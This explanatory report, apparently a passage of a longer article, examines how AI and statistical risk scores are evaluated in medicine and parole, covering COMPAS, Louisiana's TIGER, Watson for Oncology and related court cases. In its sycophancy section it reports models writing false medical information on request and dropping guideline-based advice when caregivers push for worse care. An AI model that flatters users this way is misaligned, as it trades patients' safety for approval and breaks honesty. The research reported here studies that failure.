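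Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concluded in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the wording of a claim affects these models more than whether it is true. The difference between discharge notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the false claims in them also differed. Cold milk can sound like a plausible home remedy in a long note, whereas the training data may have included people debunking a popular internet myth.

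Another part of the study is more convincing because it changed only the framing of each claim. The models accepted more false statements when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed them. The acceptance rate fell by nearly 20 percentage points when the prompt added that many people agreed.

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarise notes. If a summary repeats a false recommendation, the next doctor may have no reason to doubt it. Prison officers have similarly copied inaccurate information from one OASys report into the next.

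### Giving users the care they ask for

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models often wrote false medical information on request, even when they had the knowledge to recognise that the request made no sense. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy".

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests chatbots in conversations about someone else's care. Its 450 cases are based on clinical guidelines, and in each one a parent, an adult child or a pet owner asks for advice. In one version of the conversation, the caregiver asked what to do and then asked follow-up questions. In another, the caregiver wanted a specific treatment that is worse according to the guidelines. The patient's condition was identical in both versions, and another language model wrote the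 caregiver's messages.

The table covers cases in which the model gave appropriate advice when first asked neutrally. It shows the percentage in which the model gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges.

| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
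| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8 | 74.9 |

Most models initially resisted giving inappropriate advice. Claude Sonnet 5 had given it in 7 percent of cases after the caregiver's first message, but in 42 percent after the second. In one conversation, it gave reasons against acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, then offered the medicine anyway.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated which advice was inappropriate, and it seems to have been stricter than people. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. On the cases that allowed a direct comparison, the stated preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20 and 17 percentage points in the trainees' ratings, and by 47 in the model's. The effect is probably real but may be less than half as large as the table suggests.

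Some of the changes in advice may also be defensible. When caregivers wanted the worse option and stressed what they could realistically manage, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 33.9 to 65.2 percent. A real doctor might settle for second-best care if a family can't provide the best.

Mishra and colleagues thought it might matter whether the user or someone else would suffer the consequences. In a set of cases about older adults, the models gave way about equally often when the patient asked and when the patient's child did. The models seldom asked what the patient wanted. Adding an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first helped only partly. In the children's cases, it cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 gave way from 56.7 to 42.1 percent.

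Training on human approval would explain this behaviour, because people tend to like answers that agree with them, but the benchmark does not test that explanation. Models differ in how sycophantic they are, which shows that sycophancy isn't a fixed property of the technology.

### Higher scores, less popular answers

Developers can also train a model to score well on a medical task, and doctors may not like the result. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) used more than 8,000 treatment records from a Chinese hospital. The researchers trained a model to reproduce the doctors' diagnoses and treatment plans. They then trained a copy further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same case and training makes those with higher rewards than the others more likely.

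The extra training raised the model's agreement with the recorded choice of treatment from 73.8 to 76.5 percent. But when doctors reviewed 100 cases without knowing who or what had written each plan, they preferred the simpler model.

| Author of the plan | Share of cases in which doctors chose it as best |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to imitate | 51.2% |
| Model with reinforcement learning | 26.2% |
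| The patient's original doctor | 22.7% |

Liu, Long and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, which seems too strong a term. The extra training improved accuracy by less than half a point, averaged over three decisions. The doctors rated the two models' diagnoses as about equally accurate, and found invented information less often in the answers of the model with extra training (15.0 percent against 18.6). They rated the simpler model higher for its reasoning and for how practical its plans were, but only by about a tenth of a point on each.

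The last row of the table is more troubling for the benchmark, because the automatic scores counted the original doctor's plan as correct, yet the reviewing doctors chose that plan least often. A model could therefore have scored perfectly by reproducing the plans they liked least. The reviewers' preference is also a proxy, because the study did not track which plans led to a healthy pregnancy.

### Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as a parole board

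*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study in *Criminal Justice Policy Review*, also uses past decisions as the standard. It compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) describes a similar pilot on criminal sentences.

Such a comparison can show how closely a chatbot imitates the people who decided the cases, but not whether those people decided well. Suppose 100 prisoners apply for parole, and 60 of them would commit no crime if released. The board releases 20 prisoners, including 12 of those 60. The table compares three imaginary chatbots.

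| Chatbot | Cases in which it agrees with the board | Cases in which it is right about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the board | 100 | 44 |
| Refuses everyone | 80 | 40 |
| Releases 45 people, 38 of them safe | 55 | 71 |

The third chatbot judges risk best, but it agrees with the board least often because it releases only 10 of the 20 people the board released. The second agrees with the board in 80 percent of cases without reading any files.

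UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) explains that Laqueur and Copus's formula predicted very similar risks for the people New York's parole board released and the people it refused. A chatbot that matched that board's decisions would keep many low-risk people in prison. Russell Sage Foundation's *Using Machine Learning to Analyze Equity in Parole-Release Decisions* also cites earlier research that found "a high degree of arbitrariness" in California's parole decisions, so some disagreements between a chatbot and past decisions would reflect only chance in how the hearing went.

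Disagreement doesn't prove the chatbot is right either, since the board may have had information or aims that the written case leaves out. A sample of 150 cases is also small. If each type of offence had 50 cases and a chatbot agreed with 70 percent of the board's decisions for one type, its true rate of agreement for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 83 percent.

Researchers could instead give a chatbot the files of people whom a board released years ago, ask which of them the police later arrested, and check its answers against the records. That would test its predictions, though only for the kind of people boards release. Researchers could also use the method of the sycophancy benchmark and change one fact at a time. If a chatbot recommends parole for a prisoner, and then recommends refusal when only the prisoner's race is different, they could tell that something is wrong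 without knowing the right decision.

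## Case histories: scores put to uses they were not built for

The chatbots in the parole pilot had no effect on anyone's release. Several other systems have been used on real prisoners and patients, and court judgments and news reports describe what went wrong. A documented case can prove that a failure is possible, and often how it happened, but not how common it is. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because prisoners have strong reason to complain when they lose a hearing over a score but stay quiet when their score is too low.

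| Case | What went wrong | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| TIGER, a prison risk score in Louisiana | New purpose | Prisoners with moderate or high ratings lost their parole hearings |
| Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York | Wrong input, and secrecy about how much it counted | One answer was wrong, but its part in the parole board's refusal is less certain |
| Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin | New purpose and secrecy | The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score |
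| Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner in Canada | Untested group | Nobody knew whether the scores were right for Indigenous prisoners |
| Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser | Invented training cases and one hospital's preferences | Unsafe suggestions, but no known injury to a patient |

### Louisiana's TIGER

Researchers at Louisiana State University and the state corrections department developed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told Verite News and ProPublica that the aim was to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would offer the most counselling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to reoffend. This fits the Bureau of Justice Assistance's record of a related 2017 grant, which funded services for 1,000 people at moderate to high risk, so a moderate rating was a reason to give somebody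 help.

LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports, however, that TIGER scores had already guided parole decisions, and that one prisoner had a score calculated for his hearing in 2016. The university was proud of this use. An older 13-question tool had rated most prisoners as medium risk, whereas TIGER rated most as low risk, which helped some of them get out. LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, against 62 percent for the older tool, but doesn't explain how it measured this.

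The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made both a low-risk rating and a unanimous panel vote compulsory for parole. Under the earlier rules, which Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020) reproduces, two votes on a three-member panel were enough if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. Prisoners who did not meet them could still win parole if the panel was unanimous. The bill does not name TIGER, so the corrections secretary could approve a different tool without a new law. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically.

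Calvin Alexander was one of those excluded. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, set for September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, although some could not have applied for parole anyway.

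Alexander's rating owed a lot to a parole violation decades earlier, when he drank and stayed out after curfew. TIGER also counts the type of crime, work history, age at first arrest and marijuana convictions. It doesn't count anything people have done in prison to rehabilitate themselves. In Catalonia's RisCanvi score, 23 of the 43 facts used can change, according to Singh and Castillo. Facts that can't change may still predict reoffending well, and they do little damage when staff use the score to decide who needs counselling. But when parole depends on the score, they leave a person with a moderate rating no way to earn a hearing.

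In 2021 the board had unanimously released Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record. Allen's warden praised his progress, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. Nearly four years later, Allen was sober and working as a truck driver. This doesn't prove the score was wrong, because if 40 in every 100 people with a rating reoffend, the other 60 do not. But the board could hear evidence that Allen belonged with the 60, and Alexander had no chance to put such evidence before it.

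### The sponsor's case, and the fall in paroles

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that unrealistic applications were getting in the way of the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica counters that the board heard 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. But a board can hear fewer cases while applications pile up, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A stronger objection is that the rule also excludes people like Allen, whom the board would have released. The board's chair said that the governor's reforms would improve public safety.

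Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. The risk ratings explain only part of this fall. Between August and mid-December, they led to the cancellation of at least 70 hearings, or about 16 a month. If the board would have granted parole at half of those hearings, the cancellations account for about eight of the 26 fewer paroles a month. The true effect is probably larger, because other prisoners with the same ratings may never have had a hearing scheduled.

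The same law made parole harder to get in other ways. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) explains that prisoners now need three years without a major disciplinary offence. After a refusal, most people convicted of violent or sexual crimes must wait five years for another hearing. Until a prisoner leaves prison, the board can also withdraw parole for any reason it considers appropriate.

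Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) compares the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

The board would have paroled about 343 people if only the number of hearings had fallen, and about 463 if only the share of people granted parole at them had fallen. The ratings can help explain why there were fewer hearings, but not why the board refused a larger share of the people it heard, since most of those heard after August 2024 should have had low ratings. The need for a unanimous vote and Landry's appointment of five of the seven members are likelier reasons. The board's director also points to reforms in 2017 that expanded eligibility.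 Many of the prisoners who benefited had already left, so the remaining cases were harder.

### Legal doubts and later changes

The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana appears to have done this by tying parole to a score that good behaviour can't lower. The Fifth Circuit (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, said in an unrelated case that a new parole rule is unlawful if it creates a sufficient risk of a longer punishment. The state could reply that the board was always free to refuse parole. Neither ProPublica's 2025 investigation nor Verite News's follow-up in January 2026 mentions a ruling on the question.

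In 2025 the legislature made one exception to the low-risk rule by creating a panel to parole immigrants for deportation (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 158 (HB 208)*, 2025). ProPublica reported that the panel released nine men at its first hearings after a few minutes each, although only one was eligible for ordinary parole. The board's director said such cases are fundamentally different because these prisoners are not returning to the community under supervision.

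The rule remains for other prisoners. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) still lists a low-risk rating among the requirements for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. The rule will apply to fewer people over time because a companion law abolished parole for most crimes committed from August 2024 onwards (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that the cuts to parole will double the prison population by 2034. By January 2026 the population had grown by about 1,700, from roughly 28,000.

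### One wrong answer in New York

New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The prison employee who completed his COMPAS assessment had wrongly ticked "yes" for one question. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

The company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret, so Rodríguez could not calculate what his score should have been. Instead, he compared his results with those of other prisoners and found a man whose answers differed from his only on that question. When staff reassessed another prisoner and changed the same answer from "yes" to "no", that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

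This is good evidence that the answer could change a score a great deal, but it did not get Rodríguez's own assessment corrected. In a New York Times article from the same year, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Wexler gives the high score as the reason for the refusal. Rodríguez won parole at a later hearing and left prison in May 2017. Nobody can know whether the board would have released him earlier with the right answer on the form, because the board could also weigh his original crime.

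If the weights had been public, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score in minutes, but staff could still have ticked the wrong box. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, note that wrong inputs have affected transparent scores too. In at least one case, such a mistake led to the release of a dangerous man, who committed a murder while on bail. They argue that errors are much easier to find in a simple model than in a complicated one. Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) summarises an op-ed in which the law professor Martha Rayner objected to the New York board's continued use of an algorithm that prisoners can't examine.

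Catalonia's rules offer prisoners more protection, because prison staff can change a RisCanvi rating they think is wrong. But the correction helps only if the people who decide on release rely on it. If the original rating stays in the file, a prosecutor who opposes parole could cite it even after staff had lowered it. Ratings can also be out of date. Singh and Castillo found that most prisoners' records had gaps between assessments longer than the intended six months, and that complete assessments were reliably available only near the end of a sentence.

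### What Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis, who was driving a car that had been used in a shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and no contest to driving the car without its owner's consent. Neither crime requires a prison sentence. According to The New York Times' *When an Algorithm Helps Send You to Prison* (2017), the judge cited several factors, including a high COMPAS score, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

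Loomis suspected that COMPAS had counted his sex against him. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) explains that he could not find out how, because the weights were a trade secret. He argued on appeal that this denied him a fair sentencing process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in State v. Loomis (2016), reasoning that he could check the facts that went into the score and that taking sex into account could make the score more accurate. Rodríguez's case shows the weakness in the first argument, because he found a wrong fact but still couldn't prove from the formula what difference it made.

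The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, for example when setting the terms of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that would justify the sentence without it. Any presentence report that includes a score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its inputs;
- the score describes groups of people and can't identify a particular high-risk person;
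- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population;
- the corrections department was meant to use it for decisions after sentencing, such as treatment, supervision and parole.

These limits are hard to apply. The court also let judges use the score when considering whether an offender could live safely in the community, as long as the score did not settle the matter. For someone like Loomis, who faced either probation or prison, that question is almost the same as whether to lock him up. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who learns that a score may be too high for Black defendants still doesn't know by how much. The justices also had trouble understanding the tool. *Injustice Ex Machina* quotes a concurring opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who wrote that the court had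 repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available".

The case established how Wisconsin judges may use a score, but it is poor evidence that COMPAS lengthened anyone's sentence. The trial judge later said he had used the score to support conclusions he had already reached, and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

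### Tools untested on Indigenous prisoners

Canada's highest court was stricter about tools that nobody had validated for the people they assessed. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual crime. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of release. Researchers had developed and tested these tools mainly on people who were not Indigenous.

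In Ewert v. Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two that the prison service had broken a law requiring it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that its assessment tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without checking. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The two dissenting judges thought that the accuracy duty covered proper record-keeping, not the validity of tests.

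The majority did not find that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners. Their scores could be too high because of unequal policing, or too low because of other differences. Researchers can find out by comparing predicted and actual reoffending within each group, as the US government's consultants did for PATTERN. The Canadian ruling required this kind of research if the service wanted to keep using the tools. That requirement seems more useful than Wisconsin's warning, which left each judge to guess how well COMPAS worked in the state.

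### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals in several countries as a source of expert advice on cancer treatment. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it.

In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents about the training. The specialists had invented patients and stated how they would treat them. They created 635 cases for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer, and very few doctors supplied the answers for each type. The training labels were therefore a few specialists' preferred treatments. Because the patients were invented, the data could not show whether they survived, as real records can despite their many faults.

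One hospital's preferences may also be unsuitable for patients elsewhere, because hospitals differ in which drugs they can get and what their patients can afford. Reported rates of agreement with local doctors varied widely. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, the program's advice on breast cancer matched the specialists' choices in 93 percent of 638 cases. STAT reported in 2017 that a Danish hospital had dropped the program after finding agreement of only about 33 percent. Like the chatbots' rates of agreement with parole boards, these figures don't show whether the advice was good.

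The IBM documents described several unsafe or incorrect recommendations. In the best-known example, the program suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carried a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the suggestion came from a test of the system and did not concern a real patient.

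The reports did not identify anyone whom the program had harmed. Doctors made the final decision, and oncologists would probably notice if the program recommended a drug that could make a patient bleed to death. They would be less likely to notice if it recommended a plausible treatment that was slightly worse than the alternative. IBM had not run a clinical trial of the program when STAT investigated it in 2017, so nobody had measured whether patients did better or worse when their doctors followed its advice.

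## What researchers recommend, and where they disagree

Most researchers who study these systems accept that the failures happened. They disagree about whether institutions should fix their predictive models, allow only readable models in high-stakes decisions, or stop using predictions to make decisions about individuals. The right answer may differ between mammograms and parole hearings, although much of the debate treats the two together.

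### Repairing the models

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the cost study with Obermeyer, argued for repair in a 2019 newspaper article, "Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People". Researchers can run a hospital's software on thousands of records to see how it scores Black patients, but they can't test a doctor that way, and she may not know why she referred one patient and not another. Once researchers find the fault in the software, the developer can change the label for every hospital at once.

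There is evidence that revising these systems can improve them. Training on a different label removed most of the racial gap in the product that ranked patients by cost, and Epic's second sepsis model performed better than its first. Berk, who worked on Pennsylvania's parole forecasts, has argued that it is fair to compare a system with the decisions officials already make, not with a perfect forecast.

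In 2015 Mullainathan and Obermeyer, with Jon Kleinberg and Jens Ludwig, gave the approach a theoretical basis. The four argued, as Wang and colleagues explain, that many policy decisions require a prediction but no knowledge of cause and effect. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't change the weather.

Researchers differ on where to start fixing these systems. Coston and colleagues would ask, before anyone builds a model, whether the task is legitimate and the data suit it. Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins researcher who also runs a company that sells clinical AI, says in NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* that good results on past records are only a starting point. Saria wants tests on new patients, monitoring, and tools that fit into doctors' routines. Marinka Zitnik's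 group at Harvard blames many failures on missing context, such as a patient's location or income, and wants that context in both the training data and the tests, according to Digital Watch's *Harvard researchers highlight contextual risks in medical AI systems*.

But even easy fixes are not always made. England's Ministry of Justice never introduced its better reoffending formulas, and many organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after the first Michigan audit. Supporters of repair can reply that parole boards improve no faster, and that a formula at least leaves evidence of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues partly agree, accepting that formal scores make discrimination more visible. The harder problem is that some labels have no better substitute. A developer can replace cost with illness, which is in hospital records, but nobody has a record of all crimes to use instead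 of arrests.

### Readable models or tested ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and one of the critics of COMPAS's secrecy, argued in a 2019 article that institutions should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. A black box is a model that is secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Many developers try to solve this by adding explanations, usually from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that if the imitation always matched the original, the institution could use the imitation alone, and if it doesn't, some of the explanations are wrong. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests.

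The parole evidence supports Rudin's argument. A formula using two facts did as well as COMPAS, and simple point scales matched a complex method in Catalonia. Wang and colleagues add that the credit-scoring company FICO found complex models only slightly better than regression and kept using regression.

Others think tested performance matters more than explainability. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to choose between a human surgeon who cures 80 percent of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90 percent but can't explain itself.

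Hinton's example assumes that the 90 percent cure rate is known and will hold for the next patient. The pneumonia networks performed best on stored records but might have been dangerous for patients with asthma. London's argument is stronger because it concerns treatments that doctors have tested on patients. It supports the mammography program that passed the large randomised MASAI trial, even though nobody can read how the program works, but not a secret parole formula that nobody has tested in that way. Rudin's argument is weaker for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist.

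A readable model can still be wrong. PATTERN is readable, but it overpredicts reoffending for Black prisoners. People may also not read a model or its explanations even when they can. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, cardiologists welcomed the explanations that came with a heart-rhythm tool, but one liked being able to tell high-risk from low-risk patients at a glance by whether they appeared in red or green, which doesn't require reading an explanation. In parole, the person with the strongest reason to read the formula is a prisoner who, like Glenn Rodríguez, finds a wrong answer on the form.

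### Giving up individual prediction

Wang and colleagues object to all "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome, where someone makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 version, they make the milder claim that these systems "fail on their own terms", but on the project's web page they still call them illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. Under that standard, a parole agency would have to answer 27 questions before adopting a score, and critics would no longer have to prove harm afterwards.

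Researchers illustrate the problem with an invented US state that drops its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers by predicted accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get licenses, and some families move to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can't appeal effectively, because nobody can tell them what counted against them.

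Some of their seven objections are familiar, such as proxy labels, mismatched populations, weak accuracy and unequal errors. They also argue that a proper appeals process would use up the promised savings, and that people change their behaviour to get a better score. Defendants assessed with COMPAS, for example, are asked whether they agree that some people must be treated roughly, and can easily guess the safe answer. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys by expected years of life failed partly because it would have favoured people who had kidney failure when young, giving patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

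Wang and colleagues say all seven objections apply to all eight systems they studied. They rate their evidence as partial or circumstantial for 34 of these 56 combinations, including all seven for a life-insurance score. They blame much of this on companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but the gaps in evidence still weaken the claim that the flaws are inherent. They also treat Epic's first sepsis model as evidence of the limits of prediction, but the second version's better results suggest that some of the first model's failure came from a poor label and a lack of local training.

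The researchers' argument applies to less of medicine than of criminal justice. Their definition covers only systems that predict a future outcome, so it includes parole scores but leaves out a program that looks for existing cancer in a mammogram. They set the highest standard for cases like parole, where the state decides, the person can't go elsewhere, and mistakes have severe consequences.

### What a risk ranking is good for

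In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argued that the main question about risk scores is what they are for. They wanted courts to use statistics to understand what causes crime and what reduces it, rather than to predict who will commit it.

| 100 defendants in each group | Miss court without a reminder | Miss court with a reminder | Missed dates prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
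| Avoiding the court | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Forgetful or disorganised | 30 | 15 | 15 |

If the court ranks people by risk, it sends the reminders to the first group and prevents 5 missed dates, when sending them to the second group would prevent 15. But if it jails 100 people, it prevents 50 missed dates by choosing the first group and 30 by choosing the second. Jail prevents missed dates whatever a person's reason for missing court, so a risk ranking is enough to choose whom to jail but not whom to help. This supports Wang and colleagues' concern that predictive tools steer courts towards jailing people.

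The example also counts against their claim that they have found no problem in which a prediction alone identifies the best intervention. Pretrial detention comes close to being such a problem, like the umbrella example, if the court's only purpose is to prevent missed court dates. A prediction is no longer enough once the court also cares about what jail does to people, such as making them lose a job and making later crime more likely.

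### Human judgment is also prediction

A parole board that asks whether a man is dangerous is making a prediction, with or without a risk score. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in a 1954 book. A 2006 review of later research, cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, found the statistical methods somewhat more accurate. Estimates for New York's parole board suggest that removing a score could leave worse predictions in place and make them harder to examine.

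Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment can be inconsistent, costly and biased. They reply that people can argue about values while they decide, and that institutions have alternatives besides unaided judgment. An institution could use fixed categories, as Britain's early-release scheme does when the law sets who qualifies, though such categories are crude and organised groups may lobby for favourable ones. It could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this suits bail, and it seems no better for parole. It could also reduce the shortage that made ranking necessary.

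The four critics also concede that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. Trials could therefore resolve much of the disagreement by comparing parole boards that have a predictive score with boards that don't. The two sides have already moved closer. All four critics co-authored Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper with researchers such as Coston and Ben-Michael, who develop ways to evaluate predictive tools.

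### Asking whether patients do better

In medicine, the main dispute is over what evidence a hospital should require. In *Nature Medicine* in April 2026, Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto argued that nobody knows whether many of the tools hospitals have adopted improve patients' health. Wiens had worked on the 2024 audit of Epic's sepsis model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* reports that the two researchers want more randomised trials, measures that matter to patients, monitoring after adoption and stricter regulatory standards. They suspect that research funding rewards novelty and accuracy over tests of clinical benefit.

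ICT&Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) cites a study led by Paige Nong, which found that only two-thirds of the US hospitals that used predictive tools had checked the tools' accuracy. Evidence of effects on patients' health is much rarer. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Three is very few, even though nobody would expect a mortality trial for devices that only measure an organ or sharpen an image.

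Companies have little commercial reason to run such trials. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that regulation, payment and business models are disconnected, so AI could raise costs without improving health. They too call this "misalignment", meaning a fault in incentives. Cheatham works for a venture capital firm.

Requiring better outcomes has its own difficulty, because a useful tool can fail the test. In June 2026 NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results of a large randomised trial in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. As in the Penda Health study, a benefit to a few patients could have been lost in the average. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is generally optimistic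 about medical AI, nonetheless found "very little evidence" that language models improve health outcomes, as Marcus reports in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*

Results for hospital alarms are more encouraging. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called a hospital's emergency team when a model's alert went off. The system was associated with fewer inpatient deaths, though other changes could explain part of the difference. The hospital delegated more to this system than to an ordinary alarm, because the call didn't wait for a busy nurse to decide whether to act.

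Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia gave a broader warning in *Science*. The journal had invited them to comment on a study of AI diagnosis in emergency cases, according to The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare*. This was apparently the study in which o1-preview outperformed two doctors. They accept that the model reasons well on written cases, but argue that accuracy alone does not make it ready for patients. "We do not allow doctors to practise without supervision and evaluation," Cornelisse says in Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), adding that AI should meet comparable standards.

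Comparing AI with doctors supports a weaker standard than that of Hopkins and Cornelisse, who say success must be measured by better patient outcomes, not exam scores. New doctors qualify through exams and supervised practice, and nobody runs a trial to see whether each one's patients live longer. A better reason to hold AI to a higher standard than doctors is that a model's fault can affect patients in every hospital that installs it, not just one doctor's patients.

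### What former prisoners want

Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) used a postal survey with ten open questions for *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*. The 31 respondents had all been in California prisons, for a median of 17 years, and most had been through more than one parole hearing. Many distrusted the board's judgment. Some said commissioners expected Hispanic men to sound uneducated and treated an articulate man as manipulative.

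The men wanted help preparing for the parole hearing, such as a record of their certificates, practice hearings, plain explanations of what the board means by "insight", and Spanish versions for their families. They did not ask for an end to computer tools in parole. One wanted an AI to sort his achievements under the board's criteria and show when he had met the standard. Another thought a commissioner who refused parole against such an assessment would have to explain why. New York has a similar rule for departing from COMPAS scores.

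This is evidence that some prisoners would welcome a formal assessment as a check on the board, but it doesn't show how many would. All the respondents were men, 22 were Hispanic, and the researchers found them through re-entry organisations and personal referrals. All had left prison, so the survey missed anyone the board was still refusing to release. The researchers also asked what technology respondents would like and gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, which invites suggestions more than objections. Savage and colleagues warn that the tools could defeat their own purpose, because if software teaches prisoners to speak the board's language, the board may start to expect that language from everyone.

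### What cardiologists do when the software disagrees

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compares cardiologists with EchoGo Pro, an AI system that looks for signs of narrowed coronary arteries in ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The scans came from 854 patients in a British trial.

| Cardiologist's reading | Software: high risk | Software: low risk | Software rejected the scan |
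|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| No disease | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

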